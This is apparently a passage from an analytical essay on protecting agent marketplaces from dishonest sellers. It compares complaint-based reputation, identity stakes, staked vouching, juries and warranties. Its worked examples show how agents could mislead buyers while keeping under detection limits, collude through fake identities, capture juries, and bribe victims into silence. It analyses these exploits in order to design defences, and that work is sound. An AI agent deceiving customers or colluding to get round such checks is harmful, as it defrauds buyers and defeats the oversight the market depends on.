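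A perfectly calibrated seller would never pay a penalty, but could mislead only about 2.3% of buyers. That share rises to 8.8% if only 30% of misled buyers complain, and to 12.5% if 20% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The protection fails when misled buyers are hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and a newer model might find the limit more accurately.

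CARP's only sanction is a lower reputation, which a seller can escape by opening a new account. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and they leave collusion among sellers to future work.

### Stakes on identities

A market can also require a stake for each identity, so that an attacker's costs grow with the number of fake identities. If each stake is $100, an attacker with 1,000 fakes must lock up $100,000. *AGNT2* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes such stakes for a blockchain on which agents would sell services to one another.

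AGNT2 combines the stake with two other defences. An agent's score depends partly on how many different parties it has dealt with, so a few colluders gain little by trading with one another thousands of times. The system would also look for unnatural trading patterns and freeze the reputations of the agents it suspects. Ruan and Zhang call these measures a deterrent and acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could still succeed. They haven't chosen the size of the stake or tested the scheme against attackers.

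The amount locked up can greatly overstate what an attack costs. If the attacker gets its $100,000 back after a month and could otherwise have earned 5% a year on it, the 1,000 fakes cost about $417, or 42 cents each. The stakes become expensive only if the attacker loses them, which requires the market to prove misconduct. AGNT2 can automatically prove some offences, such as signing two conflicting account balances, but not that a translation or summary is bad. Ruan and Zhang leave disputes about quality to future work.

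Stakes favour anyone with money, whether honest or not. A $100 stake is trivial for a well-funded attacker, but a newcomer paid $0.05 per job would have to complete 2,000 jobs to earn that much. A stake large enough to deter rich attackers can exclude poorer participants, as can the entry fees that Friedman and Resnick analysed.

Warranties have a milder version of this problem because the stake depends on what the agent sells. In TruthMarketTwin, sellers could stake money without reducing their $18 production budget. If the stakes had to come out of the same $18, each warranted high-quality product would tie up $12. A seller could then afford one of these and three low-quality products, for a profit of $7. It could earn $9 by honestly selling nine low-quality products instead, so a shortage of cash would lead an honest seller to stop offering high-quality ones.

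### Stakes on vouching

A newcomer without money could ask an established agent to vouch for it by staking money. Suppose the voucher stakes $100 and loses it if the newcomer cheats. A voucher who knows the newcomer well and sees a 2% chance of cheating expects to lose $2, and might accept a $3 fee. A collusion ring that vouches for an identity it plans to use for theft expects to lose the full $100 if someone proves the theft. If five of the ring's members each staked $100 on that identity, the ring would lose $500.

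A voucher's stake deters false vouching only if it covers one newcomer at a time. If a ring can use the same $100 to vouch for 50 identities, all 50 can steal before the market settles the first dispute, and the stake comes to $2 per thief. Reserving a separate stake for each newcomer prevents this but limits how many newcomers an honest voucher can help. Newcomers who know no one with spare money remain excluded.

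Staked vouching also gives vouchers a reason to hide misconduct. An agent with $100 at risk may try to persuade a victim not to complain, or pay the victim up to $100 to stay silent. The victim would get its money back, but other buyers would get no warning.

### Who decides that a claim was false?

False complaints can be profitable when the judge makes mistakes. In TruthMarketTwin, a challenge costs $1 and wins $8 if upheld. If the judge wrongly upholds 20% of challenges to honest sellers, a dishonest buyer gains an average of $0.60 from each false challenge. An honest seller whose buyers all do this loses an average of $1.60 per sale, which cuts its profit from $4 to $2.40. Lying is then more profitable than honesty unless buyers successfully challenge more than 45% of lies, up from 25% when honest sellers never lose a challenge. Deterrence therefore depends on how much more often liars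 lose their stakes than honest sellers do.

A higher fee discourages justified challenges as well as false ones. With a $2 fee, false challenges lose money if the judge upholds fewer than a quarter of them, but a real victim with less than a one-in-four chance of proving its case would not file a challenge either.

CARP has no judge, so it can't distinguish honest complaints from organised ones. If a rival arranges enough false complaints to raise an honest seller's complaint rate from 5% to 17.5%, the seller gets the same penalty as a liar with that rate. The penalty for the most trusted sellers is 4.6 times that for a seller with no reputation. Yang and colleagues tested random mistakes by buyers but not coordinated false complaints.

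Juries can reduce individual errors but are vulnerable to collusion. Suppose a market picks jurors at random, honest jurors always judge correctly, and colluders hold 30% of the identities in the pool. Colluders then have a majority on about 16% of five-member juries and 8% of eleven-member juries. If Sybil identities raise their share to 60%, larger juries make the problem worse, because colluders control 68% of five-member juries and 75% of eleven-member juries. Stakes also create a new attack, since colluders who control a jury can accuse honest sellers and collect their stakes.

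A program can settle some disputes, such as whether a payment arrived or whether code passes a known test. Other claims, such as "this security audit was thorough", may take an expert days to assess. Hiring the expert can easily cost more than a small job is worth, and buyers who know this won't bring a challenge.

### Harms larger than the stake

A stake deters a lie only if the liar's expected loss exceeds the gain. Suppose an auditor charges $5,000 to check a smart contract that holds $10 million, and can save $4,000 by skipping most of the work. If clients can prove negligence half of the time, a stake of just over $8,000 makes skipping the work unprofitable, but that stake would cover less than 0.1% of the client's loss if a thief emptied the contract.

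The same stake would not deter an auditor that plans to share in the theft. If its share would be $1 million and the chance of proof is again one half, the stake would have to exceed $2 million. Few honest auditors could afford that for a $5,000 job. Serious flaws may also take months to appear, and the market would have to hold the stake until then, which raises the cost for honest auditors. For such jobs, limiting what any one agent can put at risk, as payment-based limits do, is safer than relying on a stake.

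Some markets can prevent harm instead of punishing it. In the barter market that Ng and Shen simulated, honest agents did better with a mediator than with binding contracts, which made an agent that failed to deliver pay its victim twice the value of one unit of goods. They also did better with a mediator than when agents could pay to punish cheats or file complaints. A mediator can ensure delivery, but it can't tell whether an audit delivered on time missed a flaw.
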